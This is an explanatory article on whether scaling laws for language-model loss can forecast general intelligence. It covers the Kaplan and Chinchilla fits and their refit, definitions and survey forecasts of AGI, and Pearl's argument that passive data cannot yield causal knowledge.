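# Scaling laws as a forecast of general intelligence, and the argument that passive data lack causal information

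## What is being forecast, and what counts as causal knowledge

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a machine-learning model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers use them to estimate how well a larger model will predict before anyone builds it. Some forecasters use these curves, together with trends in what models can do, to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, will arrive. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, argues that scaling alone will not produce AGI. In his view, a system that only receives data can learn which things occur together, but not which things cause others.

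### Training a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, billions of them in a large model) so that the true token would have received a little more. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

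p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds regardless of what causes what. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that build causal assumptions into learning systems, gives the example of rain and a slippery pavement. For purely statistical purposes, an analyst can start with the slipperiness and infer the rain, or start with the rain and infer the slipperiness, and both descriptions fit the data equally well.

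Loss is the average error of a model's predictions, usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text reads "the barometer is falling, so expect a" and the next word is "storm". A model that gave "storm" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that word. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. No model reaches zero loss on real text, because a writer could often have continued in several ways.

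In scaling laws, compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. It grows roughly with both the size of the model and the number of training tokens, since every token passes through the model. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the word more loosely, for computing resources in general, including hardware, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and the researchers checked.

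Language models are first trained to predict the next token in a fixed body of text, a stage known as pretraining. Nothing the model outputs changes what comes next in the text. In reinforcement learning, the data depend on what the model does. The model acts, by writing an answer or running a command, and receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, judged that language models of that time did the vast majority of their learning in pretraining.

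A scaling law for pretraining predicts loss. To forecast general intelligence, a forecaster also needs to define it and to infer what a model can do from how well the model predicts text.

### Definitions of general intelligence

General intelligence has no agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from about twenty years ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes a dispute in 2023, when a research team claimed to observe "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and defenders largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of AGI.

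Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of general intelligence in current use. Several require a system to perform certain work, such as most economically valuable tasks, at or above human level. Another, introduced by the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, explicitly including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead score systems against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. On their scale, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%. Other definitions are based on AI's effects, and count it as transformative once it changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A related tradition focuses on efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to acquire a new skill.

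What a forecast date means depends on how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an unusually exact definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree such a system existed, and in which year this would happen if it did. The experts' median probability was 80%, and their median year, assuming it happens, was 2050. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out that assumption, and someone who held both median views would put the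 chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%. The post is also not quite consistent, since a footnote describes the target as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher human standard with no limit on cost.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, uses two other targets. One is high-level machine intelligence, reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other is reached when every occupation can be automated. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* sets a much lower bar, counting AI as general once it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work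 jobs.

| What has to be true | Even odds by | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | One writer, Astral Codex Ten |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Researchers in the AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio.hu |
| AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | 2050, if before 2100 | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute |
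| Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | Researchers in the AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio.hu |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to take over every occupation. Yet the survey's date for the automation of all occupations is 56 years later than its date for such machines. In the 2023 round the gap was 69 years. The respondents need not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, according to a post on that round, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Sarma and colleagues read the occupations question as one about economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a lag, but according to Portfolio.hu, the question was when automation becomes possible, and the researchers who ran the survey find the size of the gap unclear. Only about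 one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

Some of the remaining spread arises because forecasters have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

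The causal objection also matters more under some definitions than others. A system might do most office work using causal knowledge that people have already written down, but it would have to discover new causes to meet another of the eight definitions, automated scientific research.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

A barometer measures air pressure, and low pressure often precedes a storm. In an invented example, pressure is low on 20% of days. A storm follows on 60% of the low-pressure days and 5% of the others, which makes 16% of all days. The barometer's needle points to "low" on 90% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others, and to "fair" the rest of the time.

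The chance of a storm when the barometer needle is at "fair" depends on whether the question is about seeing, doing or imagining. Someone who looks at the barometer and sees the needle at "fair" can put the chance at about 6%. Someone who opens the case and pins the needle to "fair" neither changes the weather nor learns anything about it, so the chance stays at 16%. If the needle pointed to "low" yesterday and a storm came, the chance that it would still have come with the needle pinned to "fair" is 100%, because the storm did happen and the needle plays no part in producing storms.

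Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, calls these three kinds of question association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). He writes the probability of y after seeing x as P(y | x), and the probability of y after someone sets x from outside as P(y | do(x)). The "do" marks the difference between finding the needle at "fair" and putting it there. He writes a counterfactual as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. In his examples, what a symptom reveals about a disease is a question of association, whether aspirin will cure a headache is a question of intervention, and whether aspirin stopped yesterday's headache is a counterfactual question. A trial cannot directly answer the last question, because nobody can rerun the same day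 without giving the patient the drug.

Pearl holds that answering each kind of question requires information of the same kind or a higher one, so passive observation alone cannot determine what an intervention would do, "regardless of how big the data". The causal hierarchy theorem is a later, exact version of this claim.

The tool for keeping the three apart is the structural causal model, a list of variables with a rule for how each one comes about. The barometer needs three rules:

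pressure := background causes of pressure

needle := f(pressure, faults in the instrument)

storm := g(pressure, other weather conditions)

The sign := means that the right side produces the left side, and not the reverse. To carry out do(needle = "fair"), an analyst replaces the rule for the needle with "needle := fair" and leaves the other two rules alone. Pressure and storms go on as before, so the chance stays at 16%. Observing the needle at "fair" leaves all three rules unchanged and selects the days on which it happened to point there, which are mostly days of high pressure. Kaddour and colleagues describe three steps for working out a counterfactual: infer the background causes from what happened, replace the rule for the variable in question, and work out the result with those same background causes.

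Pressure in this example is a confounder, a common cause that makes the needle and the storm correlate although neither affects the other. Confounding is easier to miss in medical records. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives an expensive treatment to the sickest patients and a cheap one to the healthiest. Even if both work equally well, the records will show worse outcomes with the expensive treatment.

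An analyst can sometimes correct for this without running an experiment. If the records say how ill each patient was, and if severity is the only common cause of treatment and outcome, then comparing patients of equal severity and averaging over the whole population gives the right answer. In Pearl's notation, with z for the severity:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Observational data can therefore answer a question about the effect of an action when combined with correct causal assumptions. Pearl points out that in this three-variable case the data can neither confirm nor refute those assumptions, so they must come from another source. If the records omit severity and nothing else in them compensates for the omission, adding more records of the same kind will not remove the bias.

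### Passive data and observational data

Most of the disagreement about language models depends on two terms that are easily confused, "passive" and "observational". Data are passive when the learner did not choose any action that produced them, and observational when nobody deliberately altered the system they describe. A year's log of barometer needle positions and storms is both passive and observational for someone who only reads it. Suppose, though, that the log includes a month in which the barometer's owner pinned the needle to "fair" on days chosen by coin toss, and recorded his actions and the weather. The reader still receives the log passively, but that month's entries record an experiment, which shows that pinning the needle does not affect storms.

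Lampinen and colleagues make this point about the text used to train language models. Experimental results in a scientific paper are still experimental data to someone who only reads the paper. The internet holds many records of experiments, including published trials and programmers' accounts of tracking down bugs. It also holds causal conclusions that people have drawn, which a model might repeat without being able to reach new ones.

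A record of an experiment helps only readers who can tell that it was an experiment. If the owner had logged the pinned days without marking them, the month's record would only have made the barometer look less reliable. Pearl's remark about the size of the data concerns "passive observations", which are both passive and observational, and he accepts results from controlled experiments as an input to causal analysis. The two sides dispute whether his argument also covers a learner that passively reads about other people's experiments.

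There are four main positions. Those who trust scale hold that larger models, trained on more data with more compute, will reach general intelligence and acquire whatever causal knowledge it requires along the way. Pearl and those who side with him hold that no amount of passive data can supply that knowledge, so a learner needs causal assumptions or interventions from outside the data. Lampinen and colleagues take a middle view, that a passive learner can learn a good deal from recorded experiments and explanations, including how to run its own experiments once it can act. Others agree with Pearl that a learner has to act, but reply that developers already have these systems act during training, through reinforcement learning.

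## What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are mostly power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a given factor multiplies another by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. If ten times as much compute cuts a model's loss by 11% at small scale, it does the same at large scale. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend beyond the data.

### The first fits

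Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such lines to transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss depended strongly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, but hardly at all on whether a network of a given size was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. When the other two factors were plentiful, loss fell as a power law in each. For compute, with the best model size chosen for each budget, they found

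L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and C_c is a constant that depends partly on how the researchers split text into tokens. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, since 2^(1/0.050) is 2^20. Kaplan and colleagues noted that power laws imply diminishing returns.

This formula predicts that loss will approach zero as compute grows without limit, but text is partly unpredictable, so loss must level off above zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of this in their data but knew it had to happen eventually. Their equations also contradicted each other at large scale. They had concluded that extra compute should go mainly into larger models, with the amount of text growing slowly. At some point, the loss predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss their equations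 allowed for that amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the parameter and token counts could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to fail at that point or earlier.

### A formula with a floor

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised both the formula and the advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

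L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The predicted loss is E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor of the text would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training on limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

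The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Each training token costs about two operations per parameter on its way through the network, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. Compute is therefore roughly C = 6ND, and with C fixed, doubling the model halves the text. The loss is lowest where a small proportional increase in N would reduce the second term by exactly as much as the matching decrease in D would raise the third:

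αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of text as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute, so with ten times the compute, the model and the amount of text should each be 3.2 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73, which means that ten times the compute should go to a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text.

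Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the updates to a model smaller towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs. Loss partway through a long run is higher than if the schedule had ended there, so their method underestimated how well shorter runs could perform. Most of their models were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

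Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. The fitted formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. By the same formula, this improvement is nearly as large as the one that would come from increasing Chinchilla's compute tenfold. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale, so the test provides limited evidence about the exact exponents.

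Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that the rule minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. According to the survey, a smaller model trained on far more text is cheap to run, so developers who expect many users often train one.

### A worked forecast and its refit

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which makes the second term of the formula 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or 0.083. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the third term 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.937, the same as guessing uniformly among e^1.937, or about 6.9, tokens. Under the formula, ten times the compute, with parameters and tokens each increased by a factor of about 3.2, would lower the loss to 1.865, equivalent to about 6.5 tokens.

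| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters and tokens | Loss, published fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 221 billion, 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion, 44 trillion | 1.778 | 1.863 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Under the published fit, the three tenfold steps lower the loss by 0.072, 0.051 and 0.036. The gains shrink even though the law holds exactly, because each step removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor. The law would fail if a model ended up with a higher loss than the formula gives for its size and data.

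The last column uses a correction from *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI. They recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their best fit was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. Rounding added further error, since shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens.

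The refit raises the floor by 0.13, which is a large change relative to the loss left to remove. At Chinchilla's scale, the loss above the floor is 0.247 in the published fit and 0.157 in the refit. Reaching a loss of 1.865 would take ten times Chinchilla's compute according to the published fit and roughly 800 times according to the refit. If a model trained with ten times Chinchilla's compute had a loss of 1.90, returns would seem to be flattening under the published fit, but the model would have done better than the refit predicted.

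The refit also resolves an inconsistency in the Chinchilla results. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published fit calls for about 70. With the published values, the two sides of the condition for the best split, which should be equal, are 0.028 and 0.046, so Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the refitted values, both sides are about 0.028, which makes 20 tokens per parameter close to ideal.

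The refit is still imprecise. The standard error of E is 0.03, and that of B is 1,293 on an estimate of 2,085. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had very little text for their size, and including them raises E to 1.89. For training runs of 10^26 operations or more, their fit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Forecasts of real training runs

The best-known successful forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor c, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method with "at most 10,000x less compute". Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

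The forecast came before the outcome, so it is a stronger test than a fit to existing results. But outsiders cannot repeat it, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data.

OpenAI also tried to forecast an ability, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated GPT-4's pass rate from models trained with at least a thousand times less compute. The forecasts were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only for problems that the smaller models sometimes solve, because a curve can't be fitted to pass rates of zero. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

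A more open test comes from Delphi, a family of models built by the Marin project. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a model card that points to a 2026 post by Will Held, the team registered its forecast in advance and used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, and its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. At a loss of about 2, an error of 0.2% is 0.004, far smaller than the gain from tenfold compute in the worked example. The developers reported the accuracy figure themselves. They also chose the model sizes and training recipe to make runs comparable, and forecasting across a change of recipe would be harder.

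### Why loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues warned that without a solid theory of their scaling laws, it was hard to know when to trust them. Most later explanations start from the statistics of text. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Facts and skills may be distributed similarly, with a few that help everywhere and many that rarely matter.

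A simple calculation shows how that could produce a power law. Suppose the usefulness of the k-th most useful piece of knowledge is proportional to 1/k^(1+s), and a model learns the most useful pieces first. After it has learned n pieces, the total usefulness of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^s. If n is proportional to the number of parameters, N, the loss above the floor falls as N^−s, with the exponent determined by the text.

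*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from Zipf's law by way of Heaps' law, which describes how the number of distinct words grows with the length of a text, and then Hilberg's hypothesis, which concerns how text becomes more predictable with more context.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the exponent for data from measurements of text. Their argument begins with sampling error. A training set of P tokens reveals how strongly two tokens a certain distance apart are correlated, with a random error of about 1/√P. Correlations weaken with distance n as n^−κ, so beyond some distance the error drowns them out and the model cannot use the context. That distance grows as P^(1/(2κ)). Meanwhile, the uncertainty about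 the next token falls towards its limit as n^−γ when a reader knows the previous n tokens. Combining the two gives

L(P) − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2κ))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, which means that doubling the usable context removes about 20% of the loss above the floor. For a set of Wikipedia articles, γ was about 0.265. The predicted slopes closely matched those of models trained from scratch on the two collections. But both collections are tiny by commercial standards, and the theory covers only the case where the limit is data rather than model size or compute. They also had to estimate γ from trained models, because nobody can count every possible long context.

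A much simpler system can follow a scaling law too. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a model that predicts each token from the one before it. They derived how its error falls as the model gets wider, and their curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. The model stores only which tokens tend to follow which. A smooth scaling curve is therefore no evidence that a system has learned anything beyond association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels.

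Some researchers doubt that power laws in the data cause the scaling laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) objects that much of the supporting theory concerns linear models and similar ones, which may not represent language models. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments by others that found power-law scaling even though the data contained no power laws, including experiments with models trained on random walks through a network of points. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that generic features of the networks and their training determine the exponents α and β, so better data or a better design would change only the coefficients A and B. One such feature is the step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, which makes very confident predictions difficult to produce and gives an exponent of a third when training is incomplete.

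The dispute matters for forecasting because, if the exponents are fixed, better methods lower the curve without changing its slope, and each further tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining loss. If the exponents depend on the data, developers might steepen the curve by choosing better text. The evidence favours some dependence on the data, at least outside the settings that the universality hypothesis covers. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the exponent can change with how researchers prepare the data, and warns that scaling laws lack the centuries of precise testing behind the laws of physics.

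### Where the formula stops applying

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues breaks down when there is very little training text. Its data term grows without limit as D approaches zero, yet a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a loss of only 10.8. The formula also implies that adding parameters always lowers the loss. In practice, a large model trained for too long on too little text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight curve at large compute budgets where their method assumed a straight line, which suggested that the best models for very large budgets might be smaller than they had estimated.

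The standard laws also assume that every training token is new. As developers run short of fresh text, they can train on the same text several times or have models write more. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a few repetitions were nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit faded. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a way to build this into the formula, by replacing D with an effective amount of data:

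D_eff = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 15, four passes through the text would be worth about as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much distinct text. Forty passes would be worth about 15 times as much text, and no number of passes could be worth more than 16 times as much. A fixed stock of text therefore sets a second lower limit on the loss, above the irreducible loss, and extra compute cannot get below it by repetition alone.

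Synthetic text, written or rewritten by models, might ease the limit on training data. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in mathematics with a system that turns existing training text into new material. Loss followed a predictable curve, but the improvements levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Larger models needed less of the material. A model with 8 billion parameters reached its best performance at 1 trillion tokens, while one with 3 billion needed 4 trillion. The result may not carry over to other kinds of text, because mathematics problems are unusually easy to vary.

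### What a loss forecast leaves out

A scaling law predicts average error on text like the training text. The gains partly carry over to other kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as web text, and loss fell on all of them, with a roughly constant gap between them. But all of these were ordinary written text, so the comparison gives little evidence about situations that people have not written about.

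Lower loss need not mean better answers, either. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, point out that loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on how that token ranks against the others. Suppose one model gives the right word a probability of 0.4 and a wrong word 0.45, while another gives the right word 0.3 and no other word more than 0.1. The first has the lower loss (0.92 against 1.20), but if each model outputs its most probable word, only the second is right. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a similar reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the probability that models place on the wrong options, which can change with scale independently of the probability of the right one.

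Average loss can also hide an ability that matters for only a few tokens. If one token in a thousand depends on knowing what an intervention would do, and a model raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9, its average loss falls by about 0.002, too little to stand out on a scaling curve. A model could therefore gain or fail to gain this causal knowledge without visibly changing the trend. Kaplan and colleagues made the general point in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss may conceal what look like sudden changes in ability, and the debate over such "emergent" abilities grew from that point.

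A model whose loss reached the floor, E, would assign every continuation its true probability given the preceding text. In Pearl's terms, it would be perfect at association over text, but what it could work out about interventions would still depend on what the text recorded about them.

The formula also has no variable for time, so a forecaster who wants a date must separately estimate how fast compute and data will grow.

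## The case for extrapolating from scale to general intelligence

Forecasting general intelligence from loss requires a reason to think that better prediction brings broader ability. OpenAI's GPT-3 seemed to provide one in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict text from the internet. Yet given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen took this as support for an old minority view that intelligence comes from applying simple learning methods to varied experience at very large scale.

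The strong form of the scaling hypothesis holds that once developers have a network design that keeps working as it grows, they need only train larger networks, and that more sophisticated behaviour will then appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Gwern wrote in 2020 that DeepMind instead expected to have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, with scale improving each piece.

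### The argument and its holders

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers keep increasing compute and data.
2. Loss keeps falling as they do so.
3. Lower loss brings a wider range of abilities.
4. A system with a wide enough range of abilities has general intelligence.

Scaling laws predict how loss falls as compute and data grow, but not whether that growth will continue, which depends on money and the supply of text. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, tiny by the standards of government projects, and expected scale to increase a further 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 the largest data-centre operators were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, told an interviewer he was spending more cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could ruin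 the company.

AI companies may run out of training text before they run out of money. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that companies were already using every readily available source. They estimated that transcribing all 150 billion minutes of video on YouTube would yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for its Llama 3 models, because much of the video contains little usable speech.

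Amodei is the most prominent current defender of the argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei* (2026), that he had held this view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It says that clever techniques matter little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that a system can keep improving at, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic inside the network stable. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to wars and other disruptions, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

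Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has moved further from the original view. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" that was giving way to an age of research. He thought that increasing scale another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people do. He later clarified, The Decoder (2025) reported, that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

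Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct extrapolation in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, where he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He combined growth in compute with improvements in algorithms, and expected progress by 2027 to match the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also counted on "unhobbling", his term for changes that let people get more out of an existing model. The blogger Sean Goedecke credits him with foreseeing the race to build enormous computing clusters and the importance of the software around a model.

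The meaning of "scaling" has changed since 2020. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren Millidge (2026) writes that the industry has applied the word to parameters, compute, data, reinforcement learning, and the compute a model uses while answering. He notes that clear laws exist only for pretraining loss on a fixed kind of text. When Patel said that no public scaling law existed for reinforcement learning, Amodei replied that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise log-linearly with the length of training, so each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same number of points.

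Such a relation links training to ability without using loss as an intermediate measure. But a percentage score cannot rise by a fixed amount indefinitely, and it covers only the tasks that developers chose to measure. Amodei expects the gains to spread to other tasks, as they did in pretraining. He recalled that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, and that broad ability appeared only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide sample of the web.

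### Why predicting text might require knowing causes

Gwern begins his explanation of why pretraining works with what a model still has to learn at each stage. He measures error in bits per character, where one bit is the error of guessing a coin toss.

| What the model has learned | Error, in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and where spaces fall | About 5 |
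| Words and spelling | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | Just under 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | About 2 |
| Human performance | About 0.7 |

Language models first learn easy lessons that greatly reduce their prediction error, then harder ones that reduce it very little. In Gwern's example, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", knowing the pronoun rather than guessing it reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Some of the remaining errors are causal, such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt. Gwern argues that because people's writing depends throughout on logic and causation, a model that keeps getting better at predicting it must eventually learn both.

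Memorising is an alternative to learning, but it takes more storage as the number of examples grows. A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while the procedure for addition is short and also works for larger numbers. Gwern suggests that memorised fragments work well early in training but later fall behind learned procedures, because no network can store every example in an internet-sized dataset.

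Sutskever gave a more compact version in 2023, quoted in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024). He said that predicting the next token well means you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the underlying idea the compression hypothesis, which holds that the shortest good summary of the data is a model of whatever produced them. They find it partly confirmed. In one experiment they cite, a network that played the board game Othello had built an internal representation of the board and used it to choose its moves.

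The argument is persuasive about a perfect predictor and much less so about any model that developers could build. Gwern made the same point in 2020 and compared the argument to a magic trick. He wrote that learning to reason might take more text than exists, or that a model might use all its capacity on surface detail. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he explained that models learn facts first because facts reduce the loss a lot, while reasoning only rarely helps to predict the next token.

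Gwern's 2020 essay also used human performance as a marker, asking how anyone could deny that a model understood if it could predict text as well as a person. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), he still called the scaling view broadly correct, but he listed among its anomalies that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, though it is far worse at almost everything else. He suspects that people predict the important tokens better. If so, human-level average loss does not indicate human-level ability, and the loss at which general intelligence should appear is unknown.

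In a separate post, Beren Millidge points out that causes are also hard to infer from text, because very many hypotheses about what produced it can fit it equally well, especially when it has many authors and a lot of noise. Even an ideal reasoner that weighted each hypothesis properly might be very unsure which was true. A model in pretraining can't run experiments to rule hypotheses out, as scientists do, and can only learn from reports of other people's experiments.

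### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

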